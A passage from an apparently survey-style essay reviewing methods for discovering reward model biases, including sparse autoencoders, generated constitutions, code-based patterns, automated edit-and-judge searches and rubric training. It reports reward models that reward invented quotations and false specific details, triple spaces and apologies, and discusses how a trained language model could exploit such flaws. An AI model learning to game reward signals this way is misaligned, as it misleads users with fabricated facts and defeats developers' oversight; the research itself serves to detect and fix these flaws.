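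$$\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\, p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{subject to } |c| \le n.$$

Findeis and colleagues have a language model read one preference pair at a time and propose principles that would explain the choice. They group similar proposals and keep one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining principle to all the pairs, and they keep the principles with the highest number of correct predictions minus wrong ones. Skipping this test hurt the results more than any other change they tried.

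The first test used 30 preference pairs built from three arbitrary rules, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The constitutions generated from these pairs often came close to the rules. On real human choices with every label reversed, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the labels unaided and 66% with a constitution. With the original labels, a constitution made almost no difference because GPT-4o already agreed with most of them. Agreement is therefore a poor test of any principle the language model already follows, including any bias that LLM judges share with people.

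Findeis and colleagues looked for biases by generating 400 principles from 1,000 preference pairs, picking out the suspicious ones by hand and testing those on about 13,000 pairs. Where a principle favouring numbered lists applied, it predicted 62% of choices on Chatbot Arena and 72% on PRISM. A principle favouring neutrality over information predicted 58% on PRISM but 41% on Chatbot Arena, so the method also showed that the two datasets conflict on this principle.

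Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, taking the top ten features or principles from each. Controlling for length, 43 of the 50 SAE features significantly predicted the choice, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. In a joint regression, 34 features and 21 principles were significant. The principles were broader, and those for LMArena missed the votes against refusals and the preference for Markdown formatting.

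That favours the SAE, but not by as much as the counts suggest. The language model judged each principle from its wording, whereas an SAE feature has a numerical value that doesn't depend on its description. The descriptions had an average fidelity of 0.33, so they may leave out some of what predicts the choice. The limit of ten also matters, since Findeis and colleagues did find a preference for lists on Chatbot Arena when they examined 400 principles. The most important finding on LMArena, that many votes conflict with safety, didn't require an SAE. Movva and colleagues mention that it had also been found by EvalTree, another method that prompts language models and clusters what they write.

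### An SAE against a language model as reader

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, argue more broadly that SAEs are useful for analyzing text. They run a collection of documents through Llama 3.3 70B and, for each document, record the highest activation of each of about 65,000 SAE features. The documents can come from any source, because Llama only processes the text and doesn't have to generate it.

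Researchers compared different language models' responses to the same prompts, once with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and once by having a language model describe the differences between paired responses. An LLM judge then counted how often each proposed attribute occurred. The attributes proposed with the SAE differed more in frequency between the models, and the approach without the SAE cost two to eight times as much. The SAE saved the most when many models were compared, because it has to process each response only once.

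In another test, Jiang, Sun and colleagues planted correlations by hiding ten unusual texts, such as Croatian passages full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE's list of feature pairs that occur together unexpectedly included the planted correlations. A language model given the whole collection and allowed to name up to ten correlations found them in some orderings of the texts and missed them in others, which is a weakness of asking for everything in one prompt. But the SAE's list was much longer than ten, and the researchers knew what they hoped to see in it. A fairer baseline would have had the language model read small batches and then tested its suggestions on the full set, as Findeis and colleagues do.

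Jiang, Sun and colleagues' most useful example comes from the data used to teach Tulu 3, an open language model, to follow instructions. In a sample of 10,000 examples, SAE features for maths, lists and mathematical notation in the prompt tended to appear with a feature for "hope" in the response. The responses contained the phrase "I hope it is correct", which came from a formatting instruction given to the model that wrote them. The language model baseline missed this. A list of the most repeated phrases might have caught it, but they didn't report trying one.

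They then wrote new prompts to test whether Tulu 3 had learned to use the phrase. It had, especially for problems with several parts and a named character, and it even used the phrase in answers to some coding questions. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which comes from the same base model, never used it. Tulu 3 is a language model, not a reward model, but the researchers checked a finding about the data by changing the input to the trained model, which the preference studies mostly don't do.

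About 4,000 of their SAE's features had no published description, possibly because Goodfire, which trained the SAE, had removed many harmful features. An SAE with such gaps might miss safety problems of the kind that stand out on LMArena.

### Patterns written as code

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) replaces both the SAE and the verbal principle with a line of code. GPT-4o reads examples without their labels and proposes patterns as Python expressions that are true or false for any text, such as whether a response has more than 300 words. A program runs each expression on all the data. The method keeps a pattern if it is significantly associated with a label after correction for the number of tests, and if the association also holds on a separate part of the data.

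They applied this search to the response pairs in RewardBench 2. The table shows how often a response with each pattern was the correct one. The last column is calculated from their published odds ratios.

| Part of RewardBench 2 | Pattern in the response | Correct, with the pattern | Correct, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | 18% | 58% |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | 19% | 59% |
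| Safety | Apologetic words | 89% | 24% |
| Factuality | Markdown headings | 47% | 24% |
| Maths | The words "step by step" | 50% | 21% |

For precise instruction following, none of 95 candidate patterns passed. The data may have no superficial patterns, or it may have only ones that GPT-4o could not express in code. The method also can't detect sycophancy or tone, because GPT-4o can't express them in code.

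Ravuru and Srivastava say the search recovers known reward model biases, but it didn't involve a reward model. RewardBench 2 is a test, so its patterns show how a reward model could score well for bad reasons. A model that only penalized long responses would do well on the Focus questions. Refusing is often the right answer to a safety question, so the link between apologies and correct answers isn't spurious in itself, but a reward model could gain many points there by rewarding the word "sorry". The 37-point gain from relabelling LMArena needs to be checked for such shortcuts.

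### Patterns that a model didn't learn

Ravuru and Srivastava did test trained models on another task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on the same sentence pairs and chose ten patterns that predicted the labels. GPT-4o edited each pattern out of sample pairs. A program confirmed that the pattern was gone, and a second language model checked that the correct label still applied. A person audited 100 accepted edits and agreed that 94 had kept their label.

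BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. For example, contradictions in the data often had "no" or "none" in the second sentence when the first contained a word like "there" or "is". Removing this pattern lowered BERT's estimated probability of a contradiction by about 7 points and had no detectable effect on RoBERTa. The labels were the same for both models, so no analysis of the labels could have predicted this difference.

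The pattern with the strongest association in the data failed the test on both models. Ravuru and Srivastava cite this as proof that a strong association doesn't guarantee that a model uses the pattern, but it's a poor example. The average drop was again about 7 points, and with only 27 pairs available, the test may have been too small to detect a real effect.

One reason a model can ignore a pattern is that something else in the text predicts the same labels. Suppose that in every training pair the rejected response both refuses and says "I'm sorry", while the preferred one does neither. One reward model learns to deduct 2 points for refusing and another to deduct 2 points for the apology:

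| Response | Model that penalises refusing | Model that penalises "I'm sorry" |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses and apologises | −2 | −2 |
| Helps, no apology | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses, no apology | −2 | 0 |
| Helps, and is sorry to hear about the leaking tap | 0 | −2 |

Only the first two kinds of response occur in the data, so both models have the same training loss. An SAE, a constitution and a Python expression would each identify one or both attributes, but none would show which model the developer has. The developer could find out by testing the model on the edited responses in the last two rows.

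### Preferences that didn't come from the data

A reward model can also have preferences that did not come from its training pairs. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, show that it keeps some leanings of the language model it was built on. They use the reward model to score every token in the vocabulary as a response to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, they compared two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom".

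Ten leading reward models showed the same split across 54 versions of the question. Those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, and those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The probabilities that the underlying language models assigned to these words differed in the same way.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma models, using identical settings. On about 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap narrowed for about the first third of training but never closed. With a different dataset, reducing the gap substantially took roughly 100,000 pairs. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from those built on Llama and Gemma after that many pairs.

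The two reward models probably disagree because preference training changes only the leanings that the preference pairs bear on. Few pairs bear on whether love is greater than freedom, so each reward model keeps its starting model's leaning. One-word answers are very different from ordinary chatbot responses, and the study doesn't measure how much these leanings affect the score of a full paragraph. But a description of the Skywork data would be the same for both reward models, so it couldn't explain why they disagree.

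### An edit test that connects the two

To find out whether a finding about the data holds for a given reward model, someone has to edit responses and score them with that model. For the sustainability pattern, a suitable test would be:

1. Choose new prompts. In half of them, sustainability should be irrelevant, as in the question about formal outfits. In the other half, the user should ask about it.
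2. Sample ordinary responses and make two versions of each, one with an added sentence about sustainability and one with an equally long sentence about another side issue, such as caring for the fabric.
3. Have people or a checked LLM judge confirm that the edits changed only what they should, and say which version is better.
4. Score both versions, subtract the reward for the fabric sentence from the reward for the sustainability sentence, and average the differences separately for each half.

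If the two sentences lower the reward equally when neither is relevant, the reward model is penalizing digressions, as the raters probably did. If the sustainability sentence scores lower even when the user asked about sustainability and people prefer it, the reward model has learned a spurious feature.

This shows whether the preference exists but not where it came from. Write $\tau(D,b)$ for the average difference in a reward model trained on data $D$ from base model $b$, divided by the typical spread of rewards within a prompt so that different reward models are comparable. Let $D'$ be the same data with the suspicious pairs removed or relabelled, and $b'$ another base model. Then

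$$\tau(D,b) - \tau(D',b) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tau(D,b) - \tau(D,b')$$

measure how much the preference depends on those pairs and on the choice of base model. Each comparison should use several training runs, since two runs on the same data can also differ by chance.

Movva and colleagues changed the data in this way for refusals but measured the result on benchmark questions, where responses differ in many ways. Christian and colleagues changed the base model but scored single words. Neither study edited ordinary responses. A developer who only needs to know whether a finished reward model penalises sustainability can skip the retraining, which takes the most resources.

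## An automated search that reads scored examples and tests edits

An edit test can also be part of the search. Wang and colleagues have language models carry out the whole inspection baseline. The models read scored examples, edit responses to test their guesses, and refine the guesses that pass.

The search looks for biases as defined earlier, which are attributes that raise the reward on average when added ($R(A) > 0$), even though the judge picks the version with the attribute less than half the time ($J(A) < 0.5$). The judge is Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a tie counts as half a win.

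### The loop

Wang and colleagues wrote 20 topics, such as workplace emails, how-to guides and requests for help with common unethical behaviour. Language models turned each topic into a set of prompts, and a separate search ran on each set:

1. Six open language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. A language model reads several answers to the same prompt with their scores and proposes attributes that set them apart. Merging similar proposals leaves 64 candidates.
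3. GPT-5-mini edits responses to add each attribute, and the reward model scores the results. The search drops up to 40% of the candidates, starting with the lowest $R(A)$.
4. The judge compares the edited responses with the originals. The search drops up to 30% of the remaining candidates, starting with the highest $J(A)$.
5. The search keeps the 16 candidates with the best trade-offs between a high $R(A)$ and a low $J(A)$.
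6. A language model writes four variations on each of the 16, and the search returns to step 3. The fifth and last round keeps ten.

In step 2, the language model sees inverted scores, so the responses that the reward model scored highest appear to have the lowest scores. The language model must describe what the low-scoring responses have in common, which encourages it to name faults. The instructions don't mention reward model biases, because the language model might then list biases from its training data.

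The best trade-offs in step 5 are the candidates that no other candidate beats on both $R$ and $J$. Suppose attribute A has $R = 2.0$ and $J = 0.45$, B has $R = 1.0$ and $J = 0.10$, and C has $R = 0.8$ and $J = 0.30$. B has a higher reward than C and is more clearly bad, so C is dropped. A and B both stay because A has the higher reward and B is more clearly bad.

The researchers then tested the remaining attributes on new prompts with three rewriters (GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast). Both conditions had to hold at the 5% significance level after a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of attributes tested. Without the correction, ten independent attributes with no effect would have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive. Finally, the researchers removed duplicates and kept only the attributes they thought people would dislike.

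Wang and colleagues tested the remaining attributes on a third set of prompts, where an effect had to appear with at least two of the three rewriters. If the rewriters' p-values are $p_1 < p_2 < p_3$, the combined p-value is $2p_2$, so an extreme result from one rewriter isn't enough for an attribute to pass. They multiplied this value by the number of attributes and required the result to be below 0.01.

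### Ten confirmed biases, two of them doubtful

The search ran on Skywork-V2-8B, a Llama-based model that Fein and colleagues also tested and that led RewardBench 2 at the time. It produced 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. The final test confirmed that the reward model favored 13 of them, that the judge disfavored 12, and that both were true of 10. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the three rewriters.

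| Topic | What the edit added | Change in reward | Judge win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up events | An unsourced quotation from a named official or agency | 1.10 to 1.29 | 0.08 to 0.18 |
| AI consciousness | Short clarifications in brackets | 1.47 to 2.16 | 0.26 to 0.39 |
| AI consciousness | A claim to learn continuously | 0.57 to 0.95 | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| Political opinions | An opening claim to be objective | 1.16 to 1.33 | 0.36 to 0.41 |
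| Political opinions | Triple spaces between words | 1.00 to 1.27 | 0.02 |
| Conspiracy theories | Praise for vigilance | 0.24 to 1.05 | 0.09 to 0.36 |
| Conspiracy theories | Advice to see a mental health professional if distressed | 2.46 to 3.20 | 0.17 to 0.26 |
| Conspiracy theories | Encouragement to gather evidence | −0.17 to 2.08 | 0.11 to 0.55 |
| Unethical requests | A checklist for reporting the behaviour | 0.58 to 2.07 | 0.12 to 0.33 |
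| Unethical requests | Common mistakes that get people caught | 0.12 to 1.87 | 0.21 to 0.57 |

The evidence for two of these ten is weaker than the count suggests. The test checks the reward model and the judge separately, so different pairs of rewriters can satisfy the two conditions. When Claude added encouragement to gather evidence, the reward rose by 2.08 points, but the judge slightly preferred the result. When Grok added it, the judge disliked the result and the reward fell. Only GPT-5-mini's edits met both conditions. Only its edits met both for the common mistakes, too, since Grok's edits had no clear effect on the reward and the judge preferred Claude's edits.

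GPT-5-mini's rewrites also changed the reward more in general, by an average of 2.03 points over all 17 candidates, compared with 1.31 for Claude's and 0.80 for Grok's. GPT-5-mini did all the editing during the search, so the search probably favoured attributes that earn reward when GPT-5-mini writes them. Validation can correct for this by using new rewriters, but not by using new prompts alone. In the most extreme case, a candidate about long bullet points in TikTok ideas gained 6.37 points with GPT-5-mini, 0.27 with Claude and 0.99 with Grok. Validation with GPT-5-mini alone would have ranked this as the largest bias.

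Ending an answer about Python with "Hope this helps!" raised the reward by 0.88 to 0.96 points with every rewriter, but this candidate was rejected because the judge's win rate was exactly 0.50 and the rule requires $J(A) < 0.5$. The phrase is still a spurious feature in the ordinary sense, because it raises the reward without making the answer better or worse. The edit adds three words and can leave everything else unchanged, so this is one of the cleanest results in the paper. The rule accepts only attributes that make answers worse, though language models can learn harmless ones too.

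### From a typo to triple spaces

The oddest of the ten biases began with one sampled response that contained a typo. The search reached triple spaces in four steps:

| Step | Attribute | Change in reward | Judge win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Wider gaps than normal from word to word | 0.91 | 0.22 |
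| 3 | Three spaces wherever one belongs | 0.41 | 0.03 |

The first two attributes lowered the reward, so a search based only on reward would have dropped them. The search probably kept doubled words because the judge never preferred them, so only another attribute that the judge never preferred could beat them on both reward and judge preference. The next variation raised the reward. On the final test, triple spaces added 1.00 to 1.27 points, and the judge picked them 2% of the time.

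A person reading the samples would be unlikely to think of triple spaces, because GPT-5-mini found them in none of the original responses. But a short program can make the edit perfectly, so the three rewriters' results for this attribute are almost identical.

Wang and colleagues then tried triple spaces on all 20 topics, with 240 responses per topic. The effect ranged from +2.37 points for conspiracy theories to −3.68 for workplace emails. It was clearly positive for eleven topics, clearly negative for seven and close to zero for two. The average over all 20 topics was only 0.07 points, so a search on one mixed set of prompts would almost certainly have missed the bias.

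They observe that conversational prompts asking for plain text usually show the effect. However, short explanations of science are also plain text, and triple spaces lower their score by 2.34 points. The spaces may instead garble the input and pull its score towards the middle. That would raise the scores of poor answers, such as a refusal to discuss a mayor, and lower those of good ones, such as a finished email. One way to test this is to check, within a single topic, whether the gain shrinks as the original answer's reward rises. If it does, "rewards triple spaces" is the wrong description, even though the measurements are correct.

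### The same format on different prompts

Before running the search, Wang and colleagues checked their measurements on seven well-known attributes, mostly related to format. They used 512 prompts from a broad mixture of datasets and 64 prompts that asked for how-to guides.

| Attribute | Broad prompts | How-to guides |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.39 | 1.04 |
| Lists | 0.02 | 2.30 |
| Italics | −0.60 | −0.74 |
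| Links | −0.84 | −0.10 |
| Exclamation marks | −1.02 | −0.64 |
| Affirmative opening, such as "Sure" | −0.48 | −0.86 |
| Emojis | −2.20 | −1.48 |

Lists had no effect on the broad set and the largest effect on how-to guides, so a claim that this reward model favors lists has to specify the prompts. The effect on how-to guides looks sensible, since steps are easier to follow in a list, but this check didn't use the judge to test whether the lists made the guides better. The reward model also penalized emojis and exclamation marks, so common beliefs about older reward models may not apply to this one.

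### Additions to short refusals

Most of the confirmed biases involve adding a statement to the response, and many of the original responses were very short. In one printed example, the original is "I can't help with that," and the edited version adds a sentence suggesting a mental health professional if the matter is causing distress. Such additions raised the reward by about three points on average, but almost any relevant sentence might improve the score of a five-word refusal. The rewriters had instructions to keep the length roughly the same, which is impossible when adding a sentence to a response this short. A control edit that added a different sentence of equal length would have shown how much of the gain came from the advice. Of the ten biases, only triple spaces avoid this problem completely, because they add no words.

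On prompts about made-up events, the rewriters added quotations by inventing lines such as a game studio's statement that nothing had changed. Wang and colleagues suspected that the quotation bias was part of a broader one, so they wrote their own attribute, which asked for specific details that were false but not obviously so. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 points (95% margin of error 0.51), but the judge preferred the responses containing them only 15.6% of the time. This is the most worrying result in the study, because training a language model on such a reward would encourage it to invent facts. It also fits with Fein and colleagues' finding that the same reward model penalises hedged answers.

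However, the reward model may give higher scores to specific details whether or not they are true. An invented event has no true details to compare with. Repeating the test on real events, with equally specific true and false versions, would show whether the model favors detail in general or fails to detect false details. Either would be a problem in training, but better factual data would help only with the second.

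The search found a narrow version of the bias, which the researchers then generalized. They acknowledge that the search's descriptions may be special cases of a more general bias, so someone still has to read the edited pairs at the end.

### Were the edits clean?

The definition calls for a rewriter to produce both versions of a response, but Wang and colleagues saved money by using the original as the version without the attribute. This single-rewrite comparison has the side effects that Reber and colleagues' double rewrite tries to cancel. Wang and colleagues told the rewriters to leave existing mistakes alone, which should reduce the most obvious side effect. The shortcut also assumes that the originals lack the attribute, but a third of the original answers about conspiracy theories already praised vigilance.

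The paper reports four checks on the edits:

- Presence: GPT-5-mini found the attribute in 92% or more of the edited responses for 16 of the 17 candidates. The exception was long TikTok bullets, at 77%.
- Agreement: across 4,320 edits, the changes in reward from any two rewriters had a correlation of 0.51 to 0.53.
- Minimal change: GPT-5-mini graded the edits from 1 to 10 and gave 95% to 99% of them a 9 or a 10, depending on the rewriter.
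- Recognition: a language model saw original and edited responses and guessed the attribute. In 93% of 255 cases, its guess had essentially the same meaning as the real one.

The last check is good evidence that the attribute was the main difference. But a smaller difference that recurs in every edit would bias the average, and none of the checks rules that out. A correlation of 0.5 means that one rewriter's result accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in another's. Part of that agreement comes from pooling the attributes, since some earn more reward than others whichever rewriter adds them. GPT-5-mini also graded its own edits and gave them the highest grades. Rewriters whose edits get high grades can still get very different reward results, as the TikTok bullets show.

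### A judge with its own biases

Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge not to matter much, provided it is capable and broadly shares human values. They print examples so that readers can see that the biases are undesirable. This is clear without human raters for triple spaces or invented quotations, but people might well disagree with Claude about bracketed clarifications or a suggestion to seek support, and the study has no human ratings to check against.

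A larger problem is that the search misses biases the judge shares with the reward model. In those cases $J(A)$ is above 0.5, so the search discards the attribute. This would probably happen with sycophancy, which the LLM judges in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study often preferred. *BiasScope* uses a similar cycle of discovery and validation to find unknown biases in LLM judges. Running it on the judge first would at least show which attributes the search is likely to overlook.

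### Which biases the search would miss

To measure what the proposal step misses, Wang and colleagues planted biases toward affirmative openings, section headings and lists. They used the same model as both the reward model and the judge. Whenever the attribute was present, they added $b$ points to the reward and subtracted $b$ from the judge's score. They also added random noise to both scores to simulate everything else that affects them. They then checked whether the language model proposed the planted attribute.

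The search often found the planted bias toward lists and headings, even when the noise was much larger than the bias. This is weak evidence that it uses the scores, because lists and headings are among the first features anyone would suggest, and a language model that always suggested them would pass this test without using the scores. The researchers similarly conclude that the proposals don't strictly follow the difference between high and low scorers. A planted preference for something obscure, such as naming a month, would be harder to guess.

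How common the attribute was in the responses mattered more. The success rate was highest when a fair share of the responses had it and a fair share didn't. A simple calculation shows why. If a share $q$ of responses has the attribute and the reader sees $k$ responses to a prompt, the chance that they differ on it is

$$1 - q^k - (1-q)^k.$$

A reader can connect an attribute to the reward only if some responses have it and others don't. With six responses, the chance of this is 97% for an attribute found in half of all responses, 6% for one found in one in a hundred, and 0.6% for one found in one in a thousand.

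Variation partly solves this problem. Triple spaces, the checklist for reporting unethical behaviour and the claim to be objective each occurred in fewer than 1% of the original responses, and all three are among the ten confirmed biases. But each variation starts from an existing attribute, so variation can't reach a rare attribute that is unlike anything in the samples.

### Five rounds or one

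Wang and colleagues also tested whether repeated rounds beat a single large batch of guesses. Every version of the search tested 320 candidates. The five-round version started with 64 guesses and then tested 64 variations in each of four further rounds, while the flat version tested all 320 at once. An intermediate version used three rounds.

They scored each list of validated biases by total strength, with a discount for near-duplicates. With the attributes in order of $R(A)$ and $\mathbf{e}_i$ as the embedding of each description, the score is

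$$\sum_i R(A_i)\,\big(1 - \max_{j<i}\, \mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{e}_j\big).$$

Two biases worth 2.0 and 1.5 points score 3.2 together if their similarity is 0.2, but only 2.15 if it is 0.9.

The five-round search did best, followed by the three-round search and then the one-round search. Each version ran only once, and only six topics produced anything to compare, so the paper is right that firm conclusions require more runs. Better ideas may explain only part of the difference. The longer searches test surviving candidates on new prompts in every round, so a candidate that did well by luck tends to drop out, whereas the one-round search picks its ten finalists after a single measurement on 32 prompts. Measuring its best candidates a second time would make the comparison fairer.

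### A remark about SAEs

The study compares this method with SAEs in only one sentence. The researchers' first attempts to find undesirable SAE features that raise the reward were "not as fruitful", though they still consider the approach viable. This bears directly on the question that a commenter raised under *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* in 2024, and it favours the commenter's side. But it is nearly worthless as a measurement, because the paper doesn't name the SAE, explain how the team ranked its features or report how long they tried, while the automated search had a full study's worth of tuning. Researchers usually give up on an approach that starts slowly, which is reasonable but doesn't show how the two methods compare.

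The paper does suggest another use for interpretability tools, explaining quirks like the triple spaces once a search has found them. An SAE could show which features the extra spaces activate in a conspiracy answer and in a workplace email, and whether the same features account for the gain and the loss.

### Will a trained model use them?

A language model may never learn to exploit a bias toward text it would hardly ever write, such as "Thank you. No problem!" Wang and colleagues concede this for some of their biases, and triple spaces are the obvious example. An accidental double space might be a first step if it already earned slightly more reward, but the study didn't measure that. This doubt doesn't apply to an invented quotation or "Hope this helps!", because chatbots already write sentences like these.

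The prompts and responses are artificial as well. Language models wrote the prompts from the handwritten topics, and some of the responses came from models with as few as one billion parameters. A chatbot that normally explains its refusals would gain less from an extra sentence. The experiments also cover only one family of reward models, mainly because of the cost of calling the judge.

### Scoring every one-word answer

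A search that depends on proposals can never show that it is complete. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, the source of the "Love" and "Freedom" result, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) avoided proposals by scoring every possible one-token answer with ten reward models, whose vocabularies have about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens.

The lowest-ranked items were as informative as the highest-ranked. One small Llama-based model gave its lowest scores to fragments of code and to the word "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues also compared the reward models' rankings with those from a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. Visitors ranked "Black people" about 203rd of some 7,500 items, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. The researchers suspect that such groups appear in the training data mostly in harmful responses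 that raters rejected. The main strength of an exhaustive search is that it can find problems like this without anyone suspecting them in advance.

Longer answers are far too numerous to score this way. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are $V^L$ responses of length $L$. For $V = 128{,}000$, there are 16 billion responses of two tokens and about $2 \times 10^{15}$ of three. According to the paper, the relevance of its one-word findings to real use is uncertain. Swapping one group's name for another's in ordinary responses and comparing the scores would test this relevance.

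For longer answers, Christian and colleagues replaced the exhaustive search with one that repeatedly swaps tokens, guided by the gradient of the reward. On a small Gemma-based model, the best single token, "LOVE", scored 4.56, while a three-token string made of two asterisks and "LIFE." scored 9.45. Most of the highest-scoring strings contain double asterisks, which mark bold type. Bold was also the only format that Skywork-V2-8B, a different model, rewarded on broad prompts, but the match may be a coincidence. The longer strings are mostly ungrammatical, so a reader has to guess which part raised the reward.

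### Searches that return examples

Other methods search for fluent responses that a reward model scores wrongly, without explaining why. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) presents Adv-RM, which finds low-quality responses with high scores and adds them to the training data. It detects errors with an ensemble of reward models, so it can miss a response that they all overrate, just as Wang and colleagues' search misses a bias that the judge shares. The procedure takes about three times as much compute as standard RLHF training.

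Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model to steer the writing. To get a good response with an undeservedly low score, they start from a language model trained to write preferred responses. At each position they take its $k$ most likely next tokens and choose the one that minimises

$$r(x, [y_{<i}, v]) - \alpha \log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the text so far, $v$ the candidate token and $\pi$ its probability under the language model. The first term pushes the reward down and the second keeps the text fluent. (The paper prints a plus sign, which would favour unlikely words unless $\alpha$ is negative.) For bad responses with high scores, they steer in the opposite direction and start from a language model trained on reversed preferences.

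On two safety datasets, the automated search found wrongly scored good responses more effectively than random edits or the attribute-based edits of Jiang, Bewley and colleagues. For bad responses, the simpler methods were competitive. Retraining on the failures made the reward model more robust on average to padding, repetition and misspelling, and its accuracy on the unedited HH pairs barely changed, at 62.7% compared with 63.3%.

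A developer can use such examples without understanding them, an advantage over descriptions, which someone must first turn into data. But Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that their method finds failures and "not the reasons for the failures". It also can't show how many different biases the examples reflect.

The two kinds of search would work well together. The proposal step in Wang and colleagues' loop can only describe what its samples contain, and a steered search produces responses that ordinary sampling would almost never yield. The language model that writes the proposals could describe the unusual features of those responses, and the controlled edits would then show which of those features the reward model was responding to.

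## Training explanations against the reward model's own scores

Wang and colleagues' search starts over for each reward model and topic. Two other teams each trained a language model to write the explanations, using the reward model's scores as feedback. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) favoured explanations that let an LLM judge reproduce the reward model's choices, while *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) favoured explanations that correctly predicted how an edit would change the reward.

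### Rubrics that reproduce a reward model's choices

Sodhi and colleagues call their method ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization). A rubric is a written list of grading criteria, such as accuracy and tone, often with instructions for combining them. Let $p$ be the probability that the reward model prefers response $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $q$ the probability that an LLM judge prefers it when it follows the rubric. ARGO looks for the rubric that solves

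$$\min_{\text{rubric}}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y_1,y_2}\big[\text{KL}(p, q)\big], \qquad \text{KL}(p,q) = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the judge's probability matches the reward model's. If the reward model gives $y_1$ a 73% chance, a judge that gives it 95% has a divergence of 0.26, and a judge that gives it 27% has a divergence of 0.46. The objective therefore penalises overconfidence as well as picking the wrong response. The accuracy figures in the post depend only on which response the judge picked.

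Each round of training has four steps:

1. A language model, the policy, writes several candidate rubrics.
2. The judge compares pairs of responses with each rubric, and the rubric's score is how closely the judge's preferences match the reward model's.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the policy more likely to write rubrics like the high-scoring ones.
4. A review of the latest attempts goes into the policy's next prompt.

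The judge is a fixed reasoning model. ARGO needs only the reward model's scores, so it works without access to the network's internals.

### Two groups of raters

Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models, one trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users (Population A) and the other on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better (Population B).

The rubrics for Population A put relevance and concrete output, such as code or a list of names, ahead of accuracy. One described such output as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". They also listed likely biases, including a preference for responses that confirm the user's premise in a confident tone, and a penalty for declining to guess. Sodhi and colleagues interpret this as mild sycophancy. The rubrics for Population B favoured direct answers and refusals of under 60 words. They penalised invented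 details, menus of options and claims to have done something the chatbot can't do, such as sending an email.

These are useful hypotheses, and the first set would worry developers. But the two groups also had different prompts and responses, which may partly explain why the rubrics differ, as Sodhi and colleagues acknowledge. Scoring the same set of responses with both reward models would remove that difference.

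### How much of the agreement comes from the rubric?

For Population A, rubrics trained on the reward model's preferences reached about 76% accuracy on new pairs, compared with about 64% for rubrics trained on the raw human choices. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model smooths out noise in those choices, which makes its preferences easier to describe.

If each figure measures agreement with the kind of label used in training, the same rubric could produce both. Suppose the judge agrees with the reward model 76% of the time, the reward model agrees with the human choice 77% of the time, and their disagreements are independent. The judge then agrees with the human choice on

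$$0.76 \times 0.77 + 0.24 \times 0.23 = 64\%$$

of pairs. The gap would then reflect noise in the human labels and say nothing about which rubric is better.

The post omits a more important number, the judge's agreement without a rubric. That agreement could be far above 50%, as it was in Findeis and colleagues' experiments with ordinary human preferences.

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics from six methods by how accurately three judges predicted human choices when using them. The five existing methods had average accuracies between 67.5% and 68.7%, although their rubrics had little in common. One method wrote its four criteria from descriptions of the task, without seeing any preferences, and still reached 68.2%. The most accurate method had 20 criteria, but in the one dataset where Roy and colleagues measured this, a typical criterion applied to only 3% of prompts.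 The smallest judge was less accurate with the best version of Roy and colleagues' own rubric than with no rubric. Very different explanations can evidently reach similar accuracy when the predictions depend mostly on the judge.

The judge may also have relied more on its own judgement as ARGO's training went on. Early rubrics for Population B had strict caps, such as a maximum overall score of 3 for a response with an invented citation. Later ones gave each criterion a percentage weight. After about 600 steps, most of the caps and weights had gone and accuracy had risen. Sodhi and colleagues conclude that simpler rubrics generalise better, which is plausible. But a rubric without weights leaves the judge to decide which response wins when one is more accurate and the other more concrete.

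In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) asked the reasoning model GPT-6.1-sol to judge pairs of responses in which each was better on some criteria, using a rubric that didn't specify how to weigh the criteria against each other. In 29.8% of 400 cases, the model picked a winner without stating the trade-off it had assumed. A judge can therefore match the reward model by using priorities that aren't in the rubric.

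Some judges don't follow the criteria they are given. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test that pairs a response written to satisfy a criterion with one written to violate it. A judge with 7 billion parameters reversed its verdict between the two in only 37.7% of pairs, though some of the responses may have been faulty. OpenAI's judge is probably much better at following criteria, but the post doesn't include such a test.

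### Two rubrics with the same agreement

Even a judge that followed its rubric perfectly could agree with the reward model for the wrong reason. Suppose every prompt asks for advice on buying a tent. Some responses list specific tents, and the rest give general advice in prose. The reward model adds one point if a response contains a list, whether or not it names specific tents.
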